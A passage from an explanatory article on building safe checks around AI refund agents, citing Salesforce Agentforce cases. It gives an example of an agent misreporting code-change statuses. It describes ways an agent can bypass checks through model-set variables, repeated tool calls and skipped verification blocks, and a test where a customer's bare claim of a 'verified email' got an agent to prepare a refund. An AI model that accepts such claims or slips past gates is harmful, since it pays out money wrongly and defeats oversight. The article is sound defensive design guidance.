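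A delay helps even when the developer has overlooked a route around the check. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announces that deletions through the API can now also be undone for 48 hours. Because the delay is in the service that carries out the deletion, it applies however the request arrives. A shop could have its payment service hold each refund for a few hours and compare pending refunds with the list of approvals before releasing them, which would reveal any that had bypassed the check.

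### A transition that the model chooses

The second condition, that code decides the transitions, can fail even when the model doesn't name the next state. The model may set a variable, such as `refund_approved`, that code later checks to open the gate. Salesforce tells developers never to let the model set such a variable, because the gate then depends on the unpredictable choice it was supposed to replace.

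Agentforce doesn't remove a tool from the model's list after the model uses it. If the variable that makes the payment tool available stays true after a refund, the model can call the tool again, and Salesforce warns that it may do so indefinitely. The code that makes the payment should therefore reset the variable or consume a single-use approval.

A platform setting can accidentally let the model bypass a check. In Agentforce, developers can place checks in a block that runs after the model has responded. But if they have marked a tool's output as displayable, the platform leaves the loop as soon as the model chooses to show that output, and the block never runs. A refund agent could therefore skip its check that the payment went through. Salesforce recommends moving such checks to the start of the next step. Developers can find this kind of fault by forcing the model to make each permitted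 choice in a test and recording which checks run.

Some routing needs a model, for example to tell whether a message is a complaint or a question about bulbs. The developer can limit the harm from routing mistakes by placing the gate at the payment itself, so that every route to a payment passes through it. Several of the weaker models in Chua and colleagues' simulation stopped before starting the right payment workflow, which leaves a customer waiting but doesn't send money to the wrong person.

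### A check that reads what was said

An early Salesforce refund agent failed the third condition, that the check rely on facts the model cannot write. Mui's *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable* describes a test in early 2025 in which an engineer typed "my very valid and very verified email". The agent accepted this as proof of identity and prepared the refund. The redesigned agent's graph moves on only when a verification function returns success, and nothing the customer or the model writes counts as verification.

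A model can report a fact wrongly even after looking it up. Larson's agent had access to the true status of every code change and still marked some wrongly. For a refund, code should fetch the order, do the comparison, and give the model only the outcome to explain.

The fact a gate checks must also be current. In Salesforce's bank transfer, the script fetches the balance once and reuses it to avoid repeated calls. If another payment leaves the account in the meantime, the gate compares the amount with an outdated balance. The refund agent's pay function avoids this by reloading the order just before it sends the money.

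A company's own database can also contain the model's statements. If the drafting model notes in the case file that the customer has returned the lamp, a later check that reads "item returned" from that file is relying on the model, even though it queries a database. The developer has to trace each fact back to its original source, which for a return should be the warehouse's scan of the parcel. Hostile text in a complaint or an attachment can also mislead the model into recording something false, but it can't change facts read from the source system.

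### A wrong verdict

Even if the first three conditions hold, a bad refund can still go out if the check wrongly passes it. A checker that does very well in tests can fail in a new setup, as Dendron's classifier did when it screened messages for another model.

A second checker helps only by catching bad refunds that the first one passes. If each checker passes 20% of bad refunds and a refund needs approval from both, then out of 500 bad proposals, 20 (4%) get through when the checkers' errors are independent and 100 (20%) when they always err together. The shop can make the errors less alike by having code compare the amounts, giving a different model the photograph and the policy without the drafting model's reasoning, and sending expensive cases to an employee. The employee should see the order and the photograph themselves, since an agent's summary may repeat the agent's mistake. Each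 extra checker will also refuse some good refunds.

Chen and colleagues tested APSIS by pairing each faulty workflow with its repaired version, which exposed the language models that reported bugs almost everywhere. A shop can build similar pairs from past cases, such as a refund claim for an excluded kind of damage and the same claim with damage that the policy covers. A good checker has to refuse the first and pass the second. The shop should rerun these pairs whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the policy. Mui recommends testing agents on thousands of simulated conversations with language models as judges, but the shop should first measure the judges' error rates.

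Once the agent is running, customers complain when the check refuses a valid claim, but few report a refund they should not have received. The shop therefore has to audit a random sample of paid refunds. With the error rates assumed earlier for a forced check, about 1% of paid refunds would be bad. A sample of 300 would contain about three bad refunds, enough to reveal a problem but too few to measure the rate precisely.
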